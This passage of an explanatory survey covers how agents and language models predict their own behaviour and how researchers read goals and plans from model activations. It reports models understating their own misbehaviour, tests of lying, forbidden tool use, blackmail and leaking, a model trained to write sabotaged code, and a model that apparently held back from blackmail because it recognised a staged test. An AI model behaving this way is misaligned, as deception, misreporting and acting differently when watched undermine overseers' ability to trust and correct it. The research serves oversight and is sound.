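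Rabinowicz also describes a bet that avoids the problem in principle. The diner agrees to a price and a payout with no idea whether he will be the buyer or the seller, so the bet gives him no reason to prefer either drink. If he accepts a price of 30 for a payout of 100, his probability of ordering coffee is 0.3. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely this unsure which side of a bet they will be on.

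In a further argument, Levi supposes that an agent prefers option a to option b and can bet on its own choice. The agent can guarantee that a bet on a wins by choosing a, so it should be willing to pay any price up to the full payout. If its betting rate is its probability, it is certain that it will choose a. But Levi holds that an option is not really open to an agent that is certain it won't take it. That leaves only a, so there is nothing for the principles of rational choice to rule out.

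Hájek's best reply is that an agent can be certain it will choose the best option without yet knowing which option that is, and it deliberates to find out. An ideal reasoner who saw the answer immediately would have nothing to deliberate about. This reply seems right for any agent that needs time to compute, and Lloyd's proof shows that there is no general way to skip the computation. Until the planner has finished comparing the routes, a probability of 0.7 for the left-hand one can reasonably summarise what the robot has worked out so far.

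Levi calls such probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" for deliberation, though he doesn't claim that they are incoherent. Spohn likewise argues that a decision-maker picks the act he likes best, whatever its probability. This is largely true for the robot at the junction, since its planner needs the lengths of the routes and not the chance that it will go left.

Rabinowicz replies that the probabilities can still help. An agent can save time by giving little thought to an option that looks unattractive and is unlikely to be chosen. In some cases the probability of an act also affects which act is best. In Death in Damascus, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and he believes that Death has probably foreseen his choice and will be waiting there. As he leans towards Aleppo, it becomes more likely that Death is in Aleppo, so Damascus looks better. When he leans towards Damascus, the reverse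 happens. Hájek describes models by Brian Skyrms in which deliberation is this kind of repeated adjustment. If the two cities are otherwise equally good, the man's probabilities balance at 0.5 each.

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks that Hájek's examples, such as choosing a wine, are too easy. She considers someone who is deciding whether to train for a marathon and has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. In a second case, the same person is certain to train, but a lottery gives her a 30% chance of a place in the race. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. But the runner would be wrong to treat her own perseverance like the lottery, because whether she keeps training is up to her. If she gives up because the odds are poor, she is certain to fail.

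Vavova doesn't conclude that the runner should ignore the 30%. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can choose a less stressful time and arrange support. The forecast is then a reason to change the conditions, and changing them may make the forecast too pessimistic.

The disagreement here may be smaller than it seems. Yang Liu and Huw Price argue in a 2019 paper (abstract on PhilArchive) that Levi's thesis has a valid core and that some of the dispute is about terminology. Hájek reports another suggestion from Price, that an agent may have probabilities for its options but keep them from guiding its decision, as if disengaging them with a clutch. Rabinowicz considers a similar arrangement, in which one part of the mind makes forecasts and another chooses without using them.

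A builder can do this by sending the robot's forecast to the door controller but not to its planner. The policy then no longer depends on its own forecast, so a copy of the policy doesn't need further copies. People who see which door has opened may still get in the robot's way, so the builder may have to find a fixed point anyway. The robot also loses the smoker's advantage. For example, if its forecasts show that it usually runs out of power on the way to room B, the planner can't use them to schedule an earlier charge.

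## Measuring how well language models predict their own behaviour

A builder can forecast a robot's next action by running a copy of its policy. Anyone with access to a language model can do much the same by sending it a situation and reading the reply. Asking the model what it would do therefore seems useful mainly when the situation is too expensive or dangerous to set up, such as a week of work on a company's real accounts. Testers find out how far to trust the model's forecasts by checking them in situations they can set up.

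### How to take the measurement

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees.

1. Ask the model exam questions in several subjects. Whenever it answers correctly, have the user insist on a different answer, and record how often the model gives in for each subject.
2. In a new conversation, describe the situation and ask the model how often it would give in.
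3. Compare the forecasts with the recorded rates.
4. Repeat the comparison with forecasts that can't depend on self-knowledge.

Testers measure both how well forecasts correlate with the actual rates and how far they are too high or too low on average, because a forecast can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a model gives in on 10% of law questions, 30% of history questions and 50% of physics questions. A forecast of 0%, 20% and 40% has a correlation of 1 but is ten points too low for every subject. A forecast of 30% for every subject is right on average but doesn't show where the model gives in most often, and testers count the correlation of a constant forecast like this as zero.

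A high correlation still doesn't show that the model knows itself, because every model might give in most often on physics. Four controls help with this:

- Another model forecasts the first model's behaviour from the same information. If it does as well, the first model has shown no privileged access.
- The model answers the same question about AI agents in general. If its answers are just as accurate, it may only know how such systems usually behave.
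- The tester uses the average behaviour of other models as the forecast, without asking any model anything. This shows how much of the behaviour is common to all of them.
- The tester works out how well a perfect forecaster could score, given the noise in the recorded rates.

With 20 questions per subject and a true rate of 30%, the recorded rate has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) = 0.10, so it will often be near 20% or 40%. The highest correlation a forecaster can expect with the recorded rates is the square root of the correlation between two separate recordings of the same rates. If two recordings correlate at 0.64, the maximum is 0.8, and a forecast that correlates at 0.4 reaches half of that maximum.

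### Models trained to predict themselves

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) was an early collection of tests of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. In one task, Predict Tokens, the model predicts pieces of its own output. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) studied self-prediction in more depth and added a second model trained to predict the first.

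The researchers gave the model a prompt and asked about a property of the reply it would produce. For example, if the model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the second character of its reply is "u". Other questions asked whether a number would be even or odd, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers asked about properties because a model could answer "what would you reply?" just by replying. They also didn't let the model write out any reasoning before answering.

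They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then tested it on types of prompt that were not in the training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They gave other models the same number of examples of that model's behaviour:

| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the other model's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
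| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

GPT-4o was more capable than Llama, but each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did, so general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

Two further results are harder to explain without some access to the model's own processing. The first is about how well a model predicts the probabilities of its own answers. If it answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer is "a". Training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average error on such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training another model to predict Llama only reduced the error to 21.3. The training examples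 contained only the most likely answer, so Llama couldn't have learned the other probabilities directly from them.

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model, which they had already trained to predict its own behaviour, on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new examples changed the model's behaviour but included no questions about what it would do. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

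The researchers suggest that the model simulates itself, working out its reply internally and then the property it was asked about, much as the robot's builder runs a copy of the policy. This would also explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a reply. A model can't work out a whole story internally before producing the first word of its answer.

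Self-prediction also gave no advantage in predicting whether a model would change its answer when the user questioned it. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, the trained models improved on the Predict Tokens task but not consistently on any other.

### Self-knowledge or similarity?

Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and design, so Llama may learn patterns in Llama's behaviour more easily for reasons unrelated to introspection. A better comparison would be a model almost identical to the one being predicted. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) included such comparisons among 21 open models, which ranged from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some models differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start their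 training.

The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences directly, by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to them. They also asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

The models' answers showed no special match with their own probabilities. On 294 pairs of sentences about which the models disagreed, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. On average, it was only 0.03 lower when the answers and probabilities came from unrelated models. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result using encyclopaedia text, news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

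Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.20 with its own probabilities, and those probabilities correlate at 0.50 with another model's. If the answers depend only on the model's own probabilities, plus unrelated noise, they should correlate with the other model's at about 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The correlation should therefore fall in proportion to the similarity between the models. But Song and colleagues found that, after allowing for similarity, a model's answers matched unrelated models' probabilities slightly better than its own. One would expect this if the answers drew mostly on knowledge of English that the models share.

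The models were accurate when asked about grammar, so they had understood those questions. But Song and colleagues didn't train them to predict themselves, and Binder's models were also poor at it before training, so both studies can be right about what they measured. The objection about similarity weakens Binder's comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o's predictions changed to match when its behaviour changed.

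In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) followed up Comșa and Shanahan's study, in which a model judged from its recent text that its temperature setting was low. They asked four models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then report whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and neither kind of judgement was more accurate than chance.

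Their paper proposes that an AI system introspects only if its report is more reliable than anything an outsider could obtain with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is sensible, because an outsider with unlimited computing power can always run a copy of the system. But on a strict reading, even Binder's models might not meet this definition, because an outsider with access to Llama could run the prompt with about the same amount of computation and read off the second character.

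### Four kinds of self-prediction

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without any special training. Their benchmark has 796 items in four tasks, which the models must do without writing out their reasoning:

- Predict a particular word of the reply, from the first to the tenth.
- Predict which of two actions the model will choose in an ethical dilemma after it has reasoned about it.
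- Identify which of five versions of a question led to one of the model's earlier answers.
- Write ten clues to a secret word so that a fresh copy of the same model can guess it.

Only the first two tasks require a forecast. The other two are closer to goal recognition, with the model's own output as the evidence.

Across the benchmark, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), though the advantage seems to vary by task. The published table has one row of self-prediction scores, averaged over models, and ten rows, one per model, that appear to show how well each model predicted the others. If so, self-prediction scored higher on the word task (54.6% against an average of 52.3%) and the dilemmas (68.7% against 62.5%), but lower on identifying the question (39.1% against 43.4%) and on the clues (94.4% against 95.3%). The study also had no nearly identical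 models to control for similarity.

For the dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues also asked for an immediate decision, without mentioning any forecast. GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate decisions were, so the forecasts weren't just its first inclination. But a request to predict a considered choice may itself prompt a more considered answer.

### Nine tests of general tendencies

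Predicting the next word of a reply is a long way from predicting how often a model will lie or break a rule. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar measured self-prediction on nine tests of behaviour. The tests cover:

- discrimination in decisions such as loans
- accuracy on exam questions
- giving in when a user disagrees
- choosing a wrong answer that earns more points
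- lying under pressure
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- making forbidden changes as an airline's booking agent
- handing the airline customer over to a human
- blackmail, leaking and similar acts when the agent's goal is under threat.

The twelve entries were six small or medium-sized models and three more capable ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each of which took part once with reasoning off and once with a low setting. The researchers chose the wording of their questions on one part of the data, wrote down most of their predictions, and then scored the final part once. The average correlations with the models' behaviour were:

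| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's forecast for itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Model's forecast for itself, given its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's forecast for the model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| Model's forecast for itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Same question about AI agents in general, given the exact items | 0.28 |
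| Other models' forecasts for themselves, given the exact items | 0.35 |
| Average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking a model about itself didn't. The general question scored 0.28 and the question about the model itself 0.24, a difference that could easily be chance, but forecasts containing much self-knowledge should have scored higher than the general ones. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's forecasts with every model's behaviour, and found that the forecasts correlated almost as closely with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with the model's own (0.27).

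The 0.53 isn't a score that a model with self-knowledge must beat, because it measures how much the models have in common. The researchers estimate the share of the behaviour that is specific to one model as

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation with the other models' average and c is the noise ceiling. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, for example, about 56% is specific to the model. On exam accuracy the share was only about 4%, since the models mostly find the same subjects difficult, so there was hardly anything for self-knowledge to add. On forbidden changes by the airline agent it was about 97%. A model that knew itself could have done far better there than the average of the others, which had a correlation of −0.09. The models' own forecasts reached only 0.01 from a description and 0.11 with the exact items.

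After allowing for the behaviour of other models, forecasts based on the exact items still had a small correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour, mostly because of the tests on discrimination and giving in to users. This may reflect self-knowledge, or the forecasts may draw on something in the items that the models' shared behaviour doesn't reflect.

The more capable models weren't detectably better at predicting themselves. On the four tests where the researchers could compare them, their forecasts from a description had correlations 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. There seem to be no published results from this procedure for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

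### The flattering bias

Models forecast less misbehaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 15 percentage points when they worked from a description and 9 when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a higher rate is better, their forecasts for themselves were 7 points higher, so they weren't just giving low numbers for everything about themselves.

The shift probably comes partly from how models interpret the question. A model tends to state a policy ("I would not") when asked whether it would do something wrong, but to estimate a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. In a separate experiment with the six smaller models, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% for the general question. On the forbidden-tool test, every model predicted that it would never misbehave, and the forecasts were on average 42 points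 too low.

Testers can reduce some of the denial by asking the model which of two situations would make it more likely to misbehave. This raised the average correlation from 0.04 to 0.22 without showing the model the exact items. But describing the misconduct more explicitly made some models deny it more. One model's average forecast for choosing wrong answers to earn points fell from 75% to zero when the description stated exactly what the test counted.

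When a tester has to ask a model for a forecast, Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general rather than about the model itself. This removes much of the understatement, but it doesn't make the individual forecasts more accurate. When models forecast from a description, the average error was 27 points for the general question and 25 for the question about the model itself. For choosing wrong answers to earn points, the models' forecasts for themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their forecasts for AI agents in general were 31 points too high.

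People have a similar bias. In 2000, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students about a coming charity flower sale. The students predicted their own behaviour less accurately than other people's: 83% expected to buy at least one flower, and on average they expected 56% of their fellow students to do so. In the end, 43% bought one, so the students had overestimated themselves by 40 percentage points and others by 13. Epley and Dunning argued that people use what they know of human behaviour when they predict others but ignore it when they predict themselves.

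People may still have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Morris and colleagues' participants were better than observers at reporting which features of a home had mattered to them. Someone can know that he cares more about traffic than floor space and still overestimate how generous he will be. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the models showed the flattering bias but had no clear advantage in predicting where their own behaviour would vary.

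### Why agents are harder to forecast

When a test item is a single question, it contains everything the model will see before it acts. In the airline test, the agent can take up to 40 steps, and a simulated customer keeps pressing for something the rules forbid. A model forecasting from the opening message has to predict what the customer will say, what the tools will return, and how the agent will respond. It could know exactly how it responds to a given complaint and still make a poor forecast because it doesn't know which complaint is coming.

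There are also fewer records because long runs are expensive. The final airline test covered seven tasks with eight runs each. With seven tasks, a single correlation must exceed about 0.75 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Averaging over several models helps, but the results on agents remain less certain than those on single questions.

Self-prediction is also hard to measure when a model always behaves well. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never took the harmful action in 20 trials of each of the 24 scenarios involving blackmail, leaking and similar acts, so the researchers couldn't score the models' forecasts. The models may be that safe, or they may have recognised a well-known public test.

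For the models that did misbehave in these scenarios, running them in new scenarios predicted their behaviour better than asking them to predict it. The researchers had another model write the new scenarios from a brief description, then used the tested models' behaviour in them as forecasts. The correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.19 for the models' own forecasts from a description. Across all nine tests, however, this compute-intensive method averaged only 0.14, because models often behaved differently in the invented scenarios.

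### Training a model on its own record

If a model can't predict its own tendencies, a developer could try to train it to do so. Blandfort and Pawar recorded four models' tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question, fine-tuned each model on its own record, and tested it on 40 types of question held out of the training. They then measured the tendency again, in case the training had changed it.

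| Model | Own forecast and behaviour, before training | Forecast and new behaviour, after training | Forecast and old behaviour, after training | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Every model became better at predicting itself. But Qwen's forecasts fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, so it was partly describing how it used to behave. The researchers say the same of Llama, although its forecasts fitted its new behaviour better. Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, so its training record stayed accurate. A developer could record the new behaviour and train the model again, repeating this until the behaviour stopped changing. This would be a search for a fixed point, like that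 of the robot's forecast on the screen.

Training can also improve a model's score by making its behaviour more like that of other models. After training, Llama's forecasts of its own behaviour on the discrimination test improved by 0.22, but forecasts based on the average behaviour of other models also improved, by 0.13. Only the remaining gain of about 0.09 might be specific to Llama.

Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's method with 30,000 questions about single replies. Llama's accuracy on these questions rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its descriptions of its general tendencies and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 70.2%, and its correlation from 0.13 to 0.20.

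A model can learn to predict its reply to a particular prompt because it can compute much of that reply while reading the prompt. But how often it gives in to users depends on thousands of replies, and it doesn't compute all of them while reading any one prompt. The models in Binder's study probably learned to report the result of a computation, without learning much about how they generally behave.

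### Forecasting success on long tasks

The most useful forecast for someone supervising an agent is often whether it will finish the job. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict whether they would complete software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, both before they started and as they worked. Over the course of the work, most of the OpenAI models became modestly better at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they wouldn't, while the Claude models became worse at this and increasingly overconfident. An agent gains evidence about its chances as it works, but it doesn't necessarily use that evidence well.

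Training can correct much of the overconfidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents that state their confidence at every step of a text-based household task. During training, the reward for each statement depended on whether the whole attempt succeeded, not on whether the current step was right. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. For example, an agent that is always 90% confident and succeeds 48% of the time has an error of 0.42.

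The reward used a proper scoring rule, which an agent can maximise on average only by stating its true probability of success. Squared error, counted as a penalty, is a common example. If the agent has a 60% chance of success and states 60%, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Overstating the chance as 90% raises the expected penalty to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

An agent can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell when a particular attempt is going wrong. Suppose it succeeds on 90% of attempts at one task and 10% at another. If it always states those rates as its confidence, its calibration error is zero, but it can't tell which attempts at the first task will fail. The trained agents were roughly like this. They could recognise from the first step which tasks they would fail, but were less able to distinguish successful from failing attempts at the same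 task, with only some early signs of this ability in a second set of text games.

An observer who had watched other agents try the same tasks might also know which ones were hard, so these forecasts needn't involve privileged access. They are still useful for deciding which tasks to give a person from the start, but deciding when to interrupt an agent halfway through a task requires the harder kind of forecast.

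## Looking inside a model for goals and plans

Two systems can behave alike on every test run so far and still produce that behaviour in different ways. A delivery robot that looks up its turns in a table of shelves and one that works from a floor plan will pass the same tests until someone adds room C. An engineer who opens both programs can see at once that only one contains a floor plan.

A neural network is harder to inspect because nobody wrote its program line by line. It turns its input into lists of numbers called activations. In a language model, each piece of text has its own list, often thousands of numbers long, which each layer updates in turn. The numbers have no labels, so a researcher has to work out which of them, if any, stand for a goal or a plan.

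### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. To look for the destination in a robot's network, a researcher could record the activations h at the junction on 1,000 runs, along with each parcel's destination. The researcher would then fit weights w and a number c so that w · h + c is positive for parcels going to room B and negative for those going to room A. If the probe also classifies new runs correctly, the activations contain information about the destination.

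The network may still not use that information. For example, the robot's camera might pick up the address on the parcel, but the network might choose its turns based only on the shelf. The probe would then read the address correctly from the activations, even though a different address wouldn't change the turn.

To find out, the researcher needs an intervention, in which he changes an activation and watches the output. On a run to room A, he shifts the activations just far enough for the probe to read "room B" and changes nothing else. If the robot now turns right, the network was using the information the probe detected. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a readout without an intervention to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The brake light in the driving experiment likewise came on because of the braking and did not cause it.

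### Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that some agents must contain a predictive model of their environment, however they were built. They define this model as the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The proof assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities don't change
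- the agent observes the whole state and has at least two actions
- the agent takes a goal as input and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal
- for every goal made of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. For example, suppose the robot's corridor has a swing door that opens on 70% of pushes, a figure unknown to the researcher. Before pushing the door ten times, the robot must turn left to bet that the door will open at most k times, or right to bet that it will open more than k times. The robot can't influence the door, so its best strategy is to bet on the more likely outcome. That is "more than 6" when k is 6 (a 65% probability) and "at most 7" when k is 7 (62%), so the robot switches from right to left. The researcher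 can infer from this switch that the door opens on between about 65% and 74% of pushes. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to about one percentage point.

Real agents make mistakes, so the general result is a limit on the error. If P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, with P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.10 for an agent that can handle goals of 50 steps and 0.03 for one that can handle 500. Even if the second agent achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), the limit would be 0.09. So an agent can't be even moderately good at very long tasks without information about how its world behaves.

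The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues show that the policy of an agent that is optimal for the next step need not reveal anything about the probabilities. An agent whose only goal is to open the door with this push will push it whether that works 20% or 90% of the time.

They also tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the last assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to settings with incomplete observation and randomness.

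The proof shows that the agent "contains" the model only in the sense that a researcher can calculate it from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues say this doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also meet the conditions. The theorem therefore doesn't refute Diau's view that intelligence is all pattern matching.

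The method also doesn't show whether an agent has a model of itself, because the recovered probabilities describe what the world does after each action, not which action the agent will choose. The researcher supplies the agent's goal, and the method uses it with the policy to work out the model of the world. Inverse planning instead works out the goal from the policy and a model of the world.

### Planning a rhyme

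The second line of a rhyming couplet is a good place to look for a plan, because a writer who hasn't chosen the rhyme in advance may reach the end with no suitable word. An earlier Anthropic study traced poetry planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined this kind of planning in a newer model with a method they call the Jacobian lens.

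For every word in the model's vocabulary, the lens identifies a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, either immediately or later. To find these directions, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the final layer, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. If J is the resulting matrix and U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores, the scores for an activation h are

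softmax(U × norm(J × h)),

where "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns them into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are the ones the model is most disposed to say at some point.

The researchers gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night". Before the model had written any of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Next, they swapped the amounts of the "fight" and "light" directions in the activations. An activation with 5 units of "fight" and 1 of "light", for example, would then have 1 of "fight" and 5 of "light", with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme had changed too, so the planned ending was influencing the words that led up to it.

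Besides the couplet, which is only one illustration, the researchers tested such swaps on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, the model must identify the animal that spins webs as a spider before it can say how many legs the animal has. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Across all 50 questions, the swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

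The "spider" direction might work only because it includes a bit of "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs.

They could read a choice of action in the same way. They showed a model a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. Before the model answered, the lens showed "repeat" if the outcome had been happy and "switch" if it had been sad. Swapping these patterns reversed the model's choice in both cases.

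### Information a model has but doesn't use

Gurnee and colleagues also give an example of why reading a model's activations isn't enough. They gave a model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When they asked the model to name the language, it answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it continued in fluent Spanish.

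"Spanish" appeared about equally often in the lens for all these tasks, so a researcher who only read the activations would have concluded that the model used the word each time. The swap shows that continuing the text didn't depend on the word, so the model must have used information about the language in some other form.

The researchers use the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that the lens picks out, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think the brain uses to make information available to many processes at once. Anthropic reports that when the strongest J-space patterns were removed, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This result is useful for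 situation analysis because it shows that one model can do some tasks by explicitly representing a fact and others more automatically.

### Reading a hidden goal

Anthropic tried the lens on a model that colleagues had trained to write sabotaged code. As the model began responding to an ordinary coding request, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", even where the resulting code looked unremarkable. The lens showed no such words for an unmodified model. The words are a reason to investigate, but they don't identify what the model is trying to achieve.

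In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never threatened blackmail. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails, and when the researchers switched off patterns of this kind, it sometimes threatened blackmail. The model may therefore have held back partly because it recognised that the scenario was staged, although the researchers could also have removed something else that was keeping it from blackmail. A second model that never threatened blackmail might behave well even when it believed the emails were real, and researchers couldn't distinguish the two models using the ordinary test alone.

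Looking inside a machine doesn't entirely remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. If an engineer opens their reversed robot, he finds the number −1 stored for a right turn and a step that picks the lowest number. He can call the −1 a reward that the robot perversely minimises, or a cost that it sensibly minimises. The second description is much more natural, but the program runs the same way under either.

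### Can a model detect a change in its own activations?

A researcher can read a plan from a model's activations without the model being able to report it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can report on their own activations, using a method called concept injection:

1. Record the activations when the model is asked to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtract the average for other words. The difference represents the concept.
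2. Tell the model that someone may inject a thought into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the concept to the activations on some trials and leave them alone on others.
4. Count a success only if the model says that it has detected a thought before it mentions the concept, and then identifies the concept correctly.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Most failures were simple denials, such as "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected concept in that trial was "ocean", so the injection affected the answer even though the answer denied it.

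The injections might just have made the model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey therefore injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the number of "yes" answers didn't rise. He also changed the prompt so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model no longer had to say it had detected a concept in order to mention it, but the success rate was still 18%.

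In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model to name a word that came to mind, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept "bread" into the activations before the answer, the model more often said that it had intended the word, and made up a reason. Injecting the concept after the answer had no such effect. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier activations, but its explanation was as unreliable as those of the people who were handed the wrong photograph.

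Lindsey distinguishes introspection from self-modelling. A model that predicts how it would respond to a hypothetical prompt, as Binder's models did, is self-modelling, because it reports a fact about its behaviour. Lindsey reserves "introspection" for access to the model's present internal state. He requires the model's report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, without the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state before reporting it. He admits that his experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition.

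A model could have one of these abilities without the other. It could know that it usually gives in to users without detecting that it is about to do so, or detect an unusual activation without knowing its habits. Detecting an injected concept such as "dust" is also much simpler than detecting a goal, and models don't normally have concepts injected into them. Opus 4.1 was released in 2025, so current models may do much better or worse.

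### Training a model to report its own workings

Geiping calls a model's ability to report facts about its own processing proprioception, after the human sense of where one's limbs are. The facts he chose exist whether or not the model reports them, and an engineer can check them exactly. Most of his experiments use a small model with 32 sub-networks, or "experts", in each of most of its layers. A router sends each piece of text to four of them. After training, the model had to answer questions about a word in an earlier part of the conversation:

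| Question | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked highest in a given layer? | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| What was the model's strongest prediction, apart from the word that followed? | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How uncertain was the prediction? | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| What share of the routing weight went to the leading expert? | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| From which layer on did the top prediction stay the same? | 40.2% | 42.1% |

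Guessing an expert at random would be right 3.1% of the time. The lookup table gives the most common answer for the same word and question, so it shows how accurate someone could be without seeing the activations. The model did far better than the table on the first three questions but hardly better on the last two. On the routing questions that the table got wrong, the model was right 44.7% of the time.

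The model may have learned to infer the router's choice from the text instead of detecting it. Geiping tested this with cases where two experts were almost tied and tiny rounding differences decided which one the router chose. The text was identical, so only the internal state could give the answer. The model named one of the two experts, but its accuracy about which had been chosen was no better than chance. However, when Geiping changed the routing artificially, the model's reports were mostly well above chance, which suggests that they depend partly on the actual state.

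The training didn't make the model more accurate about itself in general. On Binder's self-prediction test, it scored 41.3% before training and between 38.4% and 39.9% after the final stage. Training on questions about predictions raised its score for detecting injected concepts from 0% to 20.6%, about the same as Opus 4.1's. But its false-alarm rate rose to 34.9%, so it reported injected concepts more often without necessarily getting better at detecting them.

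### Does a probe find what the researcher put there?

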